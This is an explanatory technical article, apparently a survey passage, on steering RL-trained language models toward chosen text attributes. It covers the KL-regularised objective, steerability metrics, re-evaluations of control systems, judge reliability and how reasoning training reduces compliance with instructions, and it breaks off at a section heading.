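# Controllable generation for language models trained with reinforcement learning

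## What is being controlled, and what reinforcement learning changes

Controllable generation means making a language model produce text with chosen properties, called *attributes*, such as a length under a hundred words, a formal tone, or the avoidance of a forbidden subject. *Steering* means shifting a model's outputs toward a chosen attribute when it generates text, and *controllability* is how reliably and precisely steering produces that attribute.

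Almost every language model in wide use has gone through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model generates responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and the model becomes more likely to generate the well-rewarded ones. Reinforcement learning used to be a small part of training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares it with pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from the web. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many processor-hours as pre-training for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, released in October 2026. Before anyone asks such a model for a particular tone, long training has already favoured some tones over others.

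### How a model generates text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the prompt and everything it has generated so far through many layers of computation. The numbers inside these layers are called activations. The model then outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the software picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model generates a token that marks the end.

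The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of many small choices. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the response and *π* for the policy, which is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, and *y<sub><t</sub>* are the tokens before it. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), defines controlled generation by conditioning every factor on the desired attributes, *C*, as well as on the earlier tokens. The model must therefore produce a property of the finished text through choices it makes one token at a time.

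Some attributes are harder than others to control one token at a time. A program can check a word limit exactly, but no single token satisfies it, so the model has to start concluding early enough to finish within the limit. Formality is a matter of degree, and nearly every word contributes a little to it, so one slip does little damage. When the model must avoid a topic, however, one sentence can break the rule. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of straying onto the topic, about 39% of 500-token answers would do so.

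Liang and colleagues call control of structure and wording "hard" and control of tone, sentiment or topic "soft". They also distinguish explicit control, where someone states the requirement in the prompt, from implicit control, where the text should meet a standard that nobody mentions. A user who asks for 100 words is using explicit control. A company that wants its customer-service bot never to sound irritable usually needs implicit control, because its customers will not ask for an even-tempered reply.

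### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people's judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that OpenAI applied to GPT-3. First, 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings, a second network that takes a response and returns one number. Finally, the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusted the policy to raise that number, using 31,000 prompts. Comparisons are usually turned into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards.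 A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers the response with the higher reward, and a gap of two points to an 88% chance.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs code the language model wrote, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models. Mathematics and programming suit it because correctness is easy to check. A program could reward staying within a word limit in the same way. Formality has no such checker, so training for it requires judgements from humans or another model.

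GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is an algorithm that can use rewards from any source, and it has become the standard choice for RLVR. The model generates a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts at a maths problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. GRPO uses the group average in place of the extra network that PPO usually needs to estimate expected reward.

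### The objective and its solution

One formula describes what both kinds of training aim at. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it for RLHF, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that it covers RLVR too, with only the source of the reward changed. For a prompt *x*, training looks for the policy that achieves

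$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy generates. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model *π*<sub>ref</sub>, which is the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures this movement as the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of each response's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference model. The KL penalty *β* multiplies this divergence, so a larger *β* allows less change. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

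The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy, *π*\*, gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reward, and divided by *Z(x)*, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. For any policy *π*, the objective can be rearranged into *β* log *Z(x)* minus *β* times the KL divergence from *π* to *π*\*. The first term does not depend on *π*, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so *π*\* is the unique maximum. Physicists know the same expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), research on language models largely rediscovered results that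 control theorists had reached years earlier.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a lecture on regularisation, calls the solution a "reward-tilted reference". Training moves probability among responses that the reference model could already give. A response that had no probability before training still has none afterwards, and a rare one needs a large multiplier to become common. For RLVR, *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a reward of 1 or 0. With *β* at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4. It solves a problem 65% of the time if the reference model solves it 20% of the time, but still less than 1% of the time if the reference model solves it once in a thousand attempts.

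### How far the formula describes real training

Real algorithms only approximate this optimum, and many developers have dropped the KL penalty. Lambert reports that recipes for reasoning models often set *β* to zero, and that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models of 2026, include no KL term. The formula does not hold exactly for such models, but a weaker version may still hold because the policy learns only from responses it sampled itself. Lambert cites experiments in which this alone kept the trained model closer to its starting point than supervised training did.

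Token-level measurements fit that picture. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions at the positions where their predictions differed most. Even there, the top candidates overlapped heavily. Training mostly reordered them, often by promoting a token already near the top of the base model's ranking, and seldom promoted a token to which the base model had assigned very low probability.

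Whether reinforcement learning can also build new abilities is in dispute. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) trained models on invented biographies that required both recalling facts from training and reading new facts from the prompt. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine these skills on unfamiliar material, but only if they had first mastered each one separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chained algebra problems, mastering the separate skills was not enough. A model that had seen two-part chains in supervised training learned to solve chains of three to five parts, but a model that had the individual skills and had never seen a chain did not improve. In both studies the models needed some prior ability, but the results disagree about how much. Both studies also concern reasoning. The reweighting account applies more easily to attributes such as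 tone or length, since a model pre-trained on the web has seen text in most tones and at every length.

### Why a control problem remains

Reinforcement learning has made some kinds of control easier. The reward depends on the prompt *x*, so a labeler can mark a response down for ignoring an instruction, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained models followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3 did. It is harder to control what the prompt leaves unspecified, or to get a model to follow requests that conflict with what the reward favoured.

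A small calculation shows how strong that pull can be. Suppose the reference model gives a formal and a casual answer to a prompt equally often, and labelers prefer the formal one in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of one point. With *β* at 1, the optimal policy gives the formal answer 73% of the time, matching the labelers. With *β* at 0.1, it gives the casual answer only about once in 22,000 attempts, even though labelers preferred that answer in 27% of comparisons. Training in practice stops well short of the optimum, so these figures show the direction of the pull but not its size in a trained model.

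A purely verifiable reward should change style less. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so terse and chatty correct solutions should keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. This holds only at the exact optimum, and only among answers with equal reward. Where long answers are correct more often than short ones, length rises along with correctness even though length isn't rewarded.

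Most developers want several things at once, such as helpfulness, caution and brevity, so the reward is in effect a weighted sum, with preference weights *w* that set how much each objective counts. Training fixes both these weights and whose judgement counts. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. Labelers who had produced no training data liked the results about as much as those who had, so the compromise did not suit only the people who made it. Ouyang and colleagues left open how well it would suit broader groups or questions on which people disagree.

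Users disagree, and for many attributes no single setting suits everyone. A nurse may want a blunt dosage figure, while a worried parent needs the same fact with more caution. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, argue that a separate model for each user would cost too much to train and maintain, and that individual users supply too little data to train one. PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences, has an average of 19.5 examples per person. The practical alternative is to keep one trained model and adjust what it generates.

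### Four places to intervene

The steps of generation offer four points at which someone can make that adjustment, and they require very different kinds of access.

Anyone who can send the model text can use the prompt to guide its output. A user might write "answer in two sentences", or a developer might put standing instructions in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes prompting as guidance through instructions and demonstrations in the model's input. In the formula, prompting changes *x* but not the policy. How well it works depends on how training has shaped the model's response to instructions, and some training makes that response worse.

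Whoever trains a model decides which settings to build in during training and whether users can change them. The trainer can include many different preference weights or target values alongside the prompts and reward the model according to each, so that the finished model responds to a setting supplied later. Ordinary fine-tuning instead produces one fixed behaviour per training run, and *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) calls it impractical for applications such as tutoring or customer service, where the persona has to change often.

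Next-token probabilities are the third point. Software between the model and the sampling step can raise the probability of tokens that suit the attribute and lower the rest, using a reward model, a second language model, or the same model under a different prompt. The closed-form solution suggests this approach because it also reweights the reference model, and some methods use it to adjust *β* after training. Changing these probabilities requires what *Diff Mining* (2026) calls grey-box access, which is more than the generated text but less than the model's internals. Some hosting companies return the log-probabilities of the top few tokens, with a cutoff that varies by company. That is enough to inspect a model, but a method that needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step is much easier to apply on one's own hardware.

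Editing a model's activations requires the ability to run the model and alter its computation, which in practice limits it to the developer and, if the weights are downloadable, users. The most common technique adds a steering vector, a direction associated with the attribute, to the activations at one or more layers. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that such edits can put a model into internal states that no prompt would produce. A developer therefore cannot conclude that a prompt could produce a behaviour because editing activations did, or that the model lacks an attribute because a prompt failed to produce it.

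## Defining the target and measuring control

To compare how well a prompt and a steering vector carry out the request "make this more formal but keep the length", a developer needs numbers for how formal the text is, how formal it should become, and how much its length may change. A formality score alone is not enough, because a model could make the text more formal but also double its length.

### A request as a point in goal-space

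Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, represent such requests geometrically. They measure each attribute of a text and rescale it to between 0 and 1, so that the text becomes a point in a *goal-space* with one dimension per attribute. The source text, the user's target and the model's output are all points in this space. Any measurable attribute can serve as a dimension, but Chang and colleagues chose four that fixed formulas can compute, so that a bad score would be due to the model rather than an unreliable judge.

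| Attribute | Formula | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch–Kincaid school grade, from sentence length and syllables per word | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Heylighen–Dewaele score, which rises with nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles and falls with pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Vocabulary diversity | MTLD, the average number of words before repetition passes a set threshold | 44.8 | 128.5 |
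| Length | Word count | 78 | 1,509 |

The end points of the scale come from 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and television recaps. The scale covers the middle 95% of these texts, and anything more extreme counts as 0 or 1. The choice of scale affects what counts as a large error. A change of 0.1 is about one school grade of reading difficulty but 143 words of length, so a developer who needs "same length" to mean within ten words would have to use a narrower range.

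The *steering error* is the distance between the target, **z**\*, and the output, **ẑ**:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert \mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}} \rVert$$

This number does not show whether the model changed the right attribute by the wrong amount or changed something else. Chang and colleagues therefore split it. Write **z**<sub>0</sub> for the source text, **d** = **z**\* − **z**<sub>0</sub> for the requested change and **e** = **z**\* − **ẑ** for the remaining error. Then

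$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lvert \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d} \rvert}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^{2}} \qquad\qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\left\lVert \mathbf{e} - \dfrac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^{2}}\,\mathbf{d} \right\rVert}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The side-effect score, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is the error perpendicular to that direction, divided by the size of the change the model made.

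Suppose a user wants to make a text harder to read without making it more formal. In (reading difficulty, formality) coordinates, the source is at (0.3, 0.4), the target at (0.7, 0.4) and the output at (0.6, 0.7). In the original units, the user wanted to raise the reading level from about grade 6 to grade 10 and got grade 9, while the formality score rose from 52 to 60.

- The remaining error is (0.1, −0.3), so the steering error is √(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.316.
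- The model fell 0.1 short of a requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25.
- Formality drifted by 0.3, and the text moved by √(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.424 in all, so the side-effect score is 0.71.

The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual movement (45 degrees in this example). It depends only on direction, so a tiny edit to the wrong attribute scores 1, the same as a drastic one. The score has to be read together with miscalibration, because a model that returns the source untouched has no side effects but a miscalibration of 1, and one that moves the text in exactly the opposite direction has no side effects but a miscalibration above 1.

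### How well models reach the target

To test models, Chang and colleagues paired 64 source texts with 32 goals each, which gave 2,048 rewriting requests. Each request changed three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and left the fourth alone. They sampled goals evenly, so "more formal but shorter" came up as often as "more formal and longer", although users ask for the second far more often. The prompts used "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for changes over 0.5. Because those words are vague, they rounded requested and achieved changes to the same coarse levels when scoring.

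The models, all from spring 2025 or earlier, included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in versions dated from January 2024 to April 2025, along with Llama 3 to 3.3, two Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and three Qwen3 models. The median steering error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with the 0.770 that choosing attribute levels at random would give.

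Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved. The best median side effect was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B, so a typical rewrite moved about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. A random direction in four dimensions would have a median of about 0.91, so the models did better than chance, but not by much.

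When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for harder text without mentioning formality, the text usually became more formal too. The model's steering error was 0.404 on requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 on requests to move them in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models also had higher error on the opposite-direction requests. The formulas for difficulty and formality allow either combination, since the first depends on sentence and word length and the second on parts of speech.

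Changing the prompt helped little. The researchers tried several wordings on Llama 3.1 8B, including specific editing instructions, a request to plan the edits first, and an instruction to change nothing else even if the result sounded unnatural. The best wording cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed high with every wording.

Best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the best, worked better, but the error fell slowly as the number of attempts grew. Llama 3.1 8B could produce well-aimed rewrites but rarely did. With four attempts per request, its median steering error was 0.404, lower than any model achieved in one attempt. Each further doubling of attempts cut the error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts cannot have brought it below about 0.25.

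### Training against the steering error

Reinforcement learning is suited to making rare, good answers common, as the reward-tilting formula in the previous section implies. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,072 requests with the steering error as a penalty, using only reading difficulty and formality and asking for a change in one of them at a time. They kept a small KL penalty, with *β* at 0.01. These are the average scores on 1,024 requests about texts that the model had not seen in training:

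| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before this training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by 60%, to well below the level reached by best-of-128 sampling, and nearly all of the gain came from better calibration. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's prose gives 0.121 as the score after training, but its table lists that figure for best-of-128 sampling.) Penalizing only one kind of error made the other worse. The model trained only to avoid side effects had a miscalibration of 1.463, which is worse than if it had returned every text unchanged.

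The side-effect score before training was low partly because the model copied the source word for word in 135 of the 1,024 cases (13.2%), and a copy has no side effects. If those copies counted as zero, its other answers averaged about 0.17, close to the trained model's 0.160. After training, the model stopped copying sources word for word, and its rewrites shared much less wording with them.

Chang and colleagues also report that training helped the model control the two attributes independently, but their averages support a less favourable reading. On requests to change both attributes at once, the gap in side effects between opposite-direction and same-direction requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mainly because side effects on the easier, same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects on opposite-direction requests barely changed, falling from 0.330 to 0.317.

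Measured control depends heavily on the formulas used, as an example from Chang and colleagues shows. Asked to make a news story about a television judge much more informal, the trained model wrote that she was "totally getting roasted" and added fillers such as "like" and "you know". The formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4, as requested. But the fillers also lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which raised the Flesch–Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 12.6. The rewrite therefore counted as harder to read, though many readers would probably disagree. When Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare original and rewritten texts, it agreed with the formulas 73% of the time on both formality and reading difficulty, 67% on vocabulary diversity and 84% on length, where guessing would give about 50%.

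### Newer measurements

More recent models still miss numerical style targets. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models for passages at one of five reading levels, most of which spanned two school grades. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each hit the requested level in 31.6% of cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 21.1%. With 38 passages per model, the difference is four passages, which is weak evidence about which model is better.

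Zhou and colleagues then had a program score existing passages with a readability formula and request small edits until the score fell within the target range. This succeeded in 92.5% to 98.8% of runs, depending on the model. Because the same formula guided the edits and scored the result, they claim control over the formula's score, not over how difficult people find the text.

Controlling two attributes at once is harder than controlling one, even when they seem unrelated. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) prompted three instruction-tuned models for five levels of an attribute, such as humour, and checked whether the answers matched the requested order. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect order and 0 means none. For humour in stories, Llama 3.2 11B scored 0.81 when the prompt set only humour and 0.33 when it also set a random level of persuasiveness.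 Qwen3 14B fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The size of the drop also depended on the attributes. Gemma 3 12B fell from 0.95 to 0.74 on humour in that test, but from 0.92 to 0.29 on clarity when the prompt also set politeness.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the change, so a model whose answers became very slightly funnier at each step would still score 1. Kim and Khalid (2026) measured size directly in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, to train Llama 3.1 8B to write at a requested point between very unpleasant (−1) and very pleasant (+1). Requested and achieved values had a correlation of 0.94, but the slope, which they call *gain*, was only 0.26. A gain of 1 would mean that the output moved as far as requested. When the prompt asked for the most pleasant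 tone possible, the answers averaged about 0.19. For arousal, meaning how energetic the tone is, the gain was 0.13.

Kim and Khalid trace the shortfall to the answers available in training. Even the most extreme candidates the model generated for each prompt averaged only 0.22 in strength, so there were almost no strongly emotional answers to reinforce. Using more extreme targets and a larger, more varied set of candidates raised the gain for pleasantness to 0.40, still far from 1. The same shortfall appeared when a separately trained model scored the answers, but no human readers rated them.

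### Twelve systems under the same conditions

Published scores for control methods are hard to compare because each team chooses its own prompts and classifier (a model that labels text, for example as positive or negative). Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-ran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts with the same three random seeds. They kept each system's original settings and averaged the results of three classifiers. Finding systems to test was difficult because only 10 of the 44 that met their criteria had both code and trained models available.

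For six systems, the study's own scores could be compared with published scores from the same set of prompts. Each score is the percentage of texts that the classifiers judged to have the requested sentiment or topic.

| System | Attribute | Published | Re-evaluated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 | −44.9 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 | −15.2 |
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 | −8.1 |
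| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8 | 89.7 | −8.1 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 | −2.1 |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 | +3.4 |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 | +13.2 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1 | 76.5 | +27.4 |

Five of the eight scores fell and three rose, and the average absolute change was 15 points. The correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31, so published scores were poor predictors of how a system would perform under shared conditions.

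In the largest drop, DExperts fell to 50.5% on sentiment control. With two possible sentiments, a system that ignored the request would score 50%. Another system, Multi CTG, had to control sentiment and topic together, and scored 50.1% on sentiment, 24.9% on four topics, and 12.5% on both at once, where chance would give 50%, 25%, and 12.5%. The requests therefore seem to have had no effect when Lorandi and Belz ran the two systems. The cause could be a fault in the methods or in the way the re-run fed them their instructions, so the drop may not mean that the original result was inflated.

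The study has limited bearing on current models because most of the systems it covers build on GPT-2 or other small models from before 2023. LLaMA 2 70B Chat is the only one that Lorandi and Belz describe as trained with RLHF. Given a plain instruction, it produced the right sentiment 90.7% of the time, close to the 92.6% for Prior CTG, the best specialised system. It produced the right topic 55.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Prior CTG. It included all four requested keywords in only 27.6% of texts, while C BART, a system built to insert keywords, included all four every time.

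When a model must control several attributes, its score also depends on how researchers combine the results. Many studies average the scores for each attribute, which gives LLaMA 2 Chat 71.6% for sentiment and topic. But only 48.4% of its texts had both the right sentiment and the right topic, which is what a user who asked for both would care about.

### Why one classifier is a weak judge

Lorandi and Belz also show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of classifier. GeDi, a system that reweights next-token probabilities, scored 95.0% and 97.6% on sentiment with two of the classifiers but 81.0% with the third, a DeBERTa model. Prior CTG scored between 92.3% and 92.8% with all three, so GeDi beats it with two classifiers and trails it by 11 points with the other. When the three classifiers' results are combined, GeDi ranks first by majority vote but third by average.

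The DeBERTa classifier was known to miss 27% of positive reviews on ordinary Yelp data, although it was almost always right when it labelled a review positive. It came from earlier work by Prior CTG's developers, but on topic control their classifier was less favourable to Prior CTG than the other two were. The three topic classifiers were all about 94% accurate on human-written news articles, yet their scores for PPLM's generated texts ranged from 65.9% to 81.9%.

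A single judge is even less reliable when the steering method has already used it. Best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning and loops that edit text until it passes all search for text that scores well, and some of what they find will score well because of the judge's mistakes. The score then rises faster than the quality it is meant to measure. A second judge that was not used in training or selection can reveal the problem if it does not share the first judge's mistakes.

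Measures of fluency can fail in the same way. Many studies treat high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns a text a low probability, as a sign of poor writing. In Lorandi and Belz's comparison, Falcon 40B's sentiment-controlled texts had a perplexity of 1,911, against 75 for Prior CTG's, which would suggest that Falcon's texts were gibberish. But on a related measure that allows for rare words, Falcon's texts scored as more fluent than Prior CTG's.

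### A measuring procedure

A test of "more formal, same length" that allows for these problems could run as follows.

1. Set the target in numbers and list the attributes that should stay fixed. Formality might have to rise by 0.3 while the word count stays within 5%. The attributes most likely to drift are those close to the target, here reading difficulty and perhaps warmth. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) calls their preservation "control specificity" and notes that most earlier studies checked only general qualities such as fluency. Its example is a model steered to refuse fewer harmless questions, which should still refuse dangerous ones.

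2. Test the target at the level of detail that users will need. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared broad goals, such as sounding enthusiastic, with exact ones, such as using the word "hooray". On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored around 3 out of 4 at every level of detail. A common way of building steering vectors scored 2.76 on broad goals and 0.07 on exact ones.

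3. Sample rare combinations as often as common ones. For formality these include "more formal but easier to read" and "more formal but shorter". Report them separately, because a good average can come entirely from requests in which the attributes move together anyway.

4. Run the unsteered model on the same prompts and report the difference, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) does for language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability. Count refusals, word-for-word copies and rewrites that lose the original meaning, since all of these can distort the scores.

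5. Use several judges, including one that the steering method never used, and check them against people one attribute at a time. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, had a language model score 26 properties of text and compared its verdicts with a human's on 120 pairs. They kept only the 15 properties on which the two agreed well enough. With those, they found that steering vectors for unrelated behaviours had shifted properties such as formality and ambiguity in 86% of their tests on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Perplexity barely reflected these shifts. Agreement among language-model judges also varies by attribute: *JudgeProfile* (2026) puts it at 0.92 for humour but 0.73 for readability. If a judge compares two texts, run each comparison in both orders, as Labroo and colleagues did, because some judges favour whichever text comes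 first.

6. Report miscalibration and side effects separately for each attribute, along with the share of answers that met every requirement at once. If one overall number is necessary, choose one that a single strong score cannot rescue. Xu and colleagues use the harmonic mean of three scores, for the target attribute, for following the underlying instruction and for fluency. An answer with 4, 4 and 1 out of 4 gets 2 by that measure, where an ordinary average would give it 3.

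## Steering by instruction, and how training affects compliance

The simplest way to steer a model is to state the requirement in the prompt, which a user can change with every message. One stage of training teaches a model to follow such instructions, and later stages can make it follow them less reliably.

### How a model learns to follow instructions

A model with only pre-training continues text as a web page would, so it may respond to an instruction with another instruction, a comment or an advertisement. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) measured how much later training changes this, using 22 tasks that have many correct answers and a program to check them. Given only a description of the task, the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B produced a valid answer less than 20% of the time, while the developers' instruction-tuned versions did so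 more than 70% of the time.

In RLHF, the model first learns from written demonstrations that a reply should carry out the request, then learns from rankings to follow its details. If a prompt specifies two sentences, a labeler can rank a two-sentence answer above a five-sentence one, and the reward model can learn to score the five-sentence answer low here and high where the prompt sets no limit. But labelers judge the whole answer, so they may still rank an excellent reply that runs slightly too long above a poor one of the right length.

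A reward for correct maths doesn't depend on such details. A correct solution earns 1 even if the prompt asked for lowercase letters and the response didn't use them. If complying makes correct solutions rarer, responses that ignore the request earn more on average. Developers can add a programmatic check of the constraint to the reward, but this somewhat reduces answer quality, as a later section covers.

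### What training on maths does to compliance

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark built to test whether training for reasoning weakens compliance. It has 420 maths problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions, each with one, two or three added constraints. The constraints include word limits, a required language, a ban on commas and a fixed closing phrase, and a program can check all of them. The strict score counts a response only if it meets every constraint in its prompt.

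The best of 23 open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, had a strict score of 50.7%. Model size did not reliably predict the score. Qwen3-4B scored 44.1%, higher than the 41.4% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Adding constraints made 21 of the 23 models worse at maths. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without constraints and 64.3% with them.

These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training, so Fu and colleagues also trained four Qwen2.5 models. Supervised training used about 18,000 correct solutions written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and one variant added a reward of 0.1 for marking off the reasoning in the expected format. Each cell gives the strict compliance score, then average accuracy on maths benchmarks, both in percent.

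| Starting model | Before | Supervised | Supervised, then RL | RL only | RL only, format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.0 / 1.2 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 12.5 | 9.5 / 14.6 | 11.0 / 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 / 13.6 | 7.9 / 23.1 | 7.6 / 32.8 | 10.5 / 28.4 | 14.5 / 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.3 / 18.9 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 7.1 / 24.7 | 8.3 / 24.9 | 7.6 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.8 / 20.7 | 8.1 / 29.1 | 8.6 / 40.7 | 7.9 / 32.6 | 7.9 / 32.7 |

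Fu and colleagues conclude that supervised training and reinforcement learning both reduce compliance. For reinforcement learning, the evidence comes mostly from one model, Qwen2.5 7B, which met all the constraints on 67 of 420 prompts before reinforcement learning alone and on 44 after it. The other three models lost between two and eight prompts, which could be chance. Reinforcement learning after supervised training changed the strict score by at most 0.7 points in either direction. Supervised training lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score more than reinforcement learning did, cutting it in half.

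Compliance was also low in the starting models, so it could not fall far. Some constraints are easy to meet by accident, as when a short solution stays under 500 words, so a model that ignored the instructions might still score close to 8%. The experiment therefore can't show what reinforcement learning on maths would do to a model that follows instructions well.

Differences in which strategies each training method strengthens may explain why imitation would do more damage. According to a theoretical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning strengthens all of the model's own strategies that lead to correct answers, while supervised training strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations. The supervised model therefore depends heavily on how well the teacher's habits fit its own. The same paper reports an exception, in which a supervised Qwen3 model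 beat the reinforcement-learning versions on a science test outside its training data.

Longer reasoning seems to contribute to poor compliance. Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started with a strict compliance score of 17.1%, and varied only the maximum response length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, compliance rose to 19.1% but maths accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of 8,000, compliance fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%. The difference in compliance between the two limits is 20 prompts.

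One possible explanation is that a long stretch of reasoning separates the constraint from the answer. Fu and colleagues tested this by repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B's strict score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the share solved fell much further, from 51.9% to 30.0%.

### Reasoning before the answer

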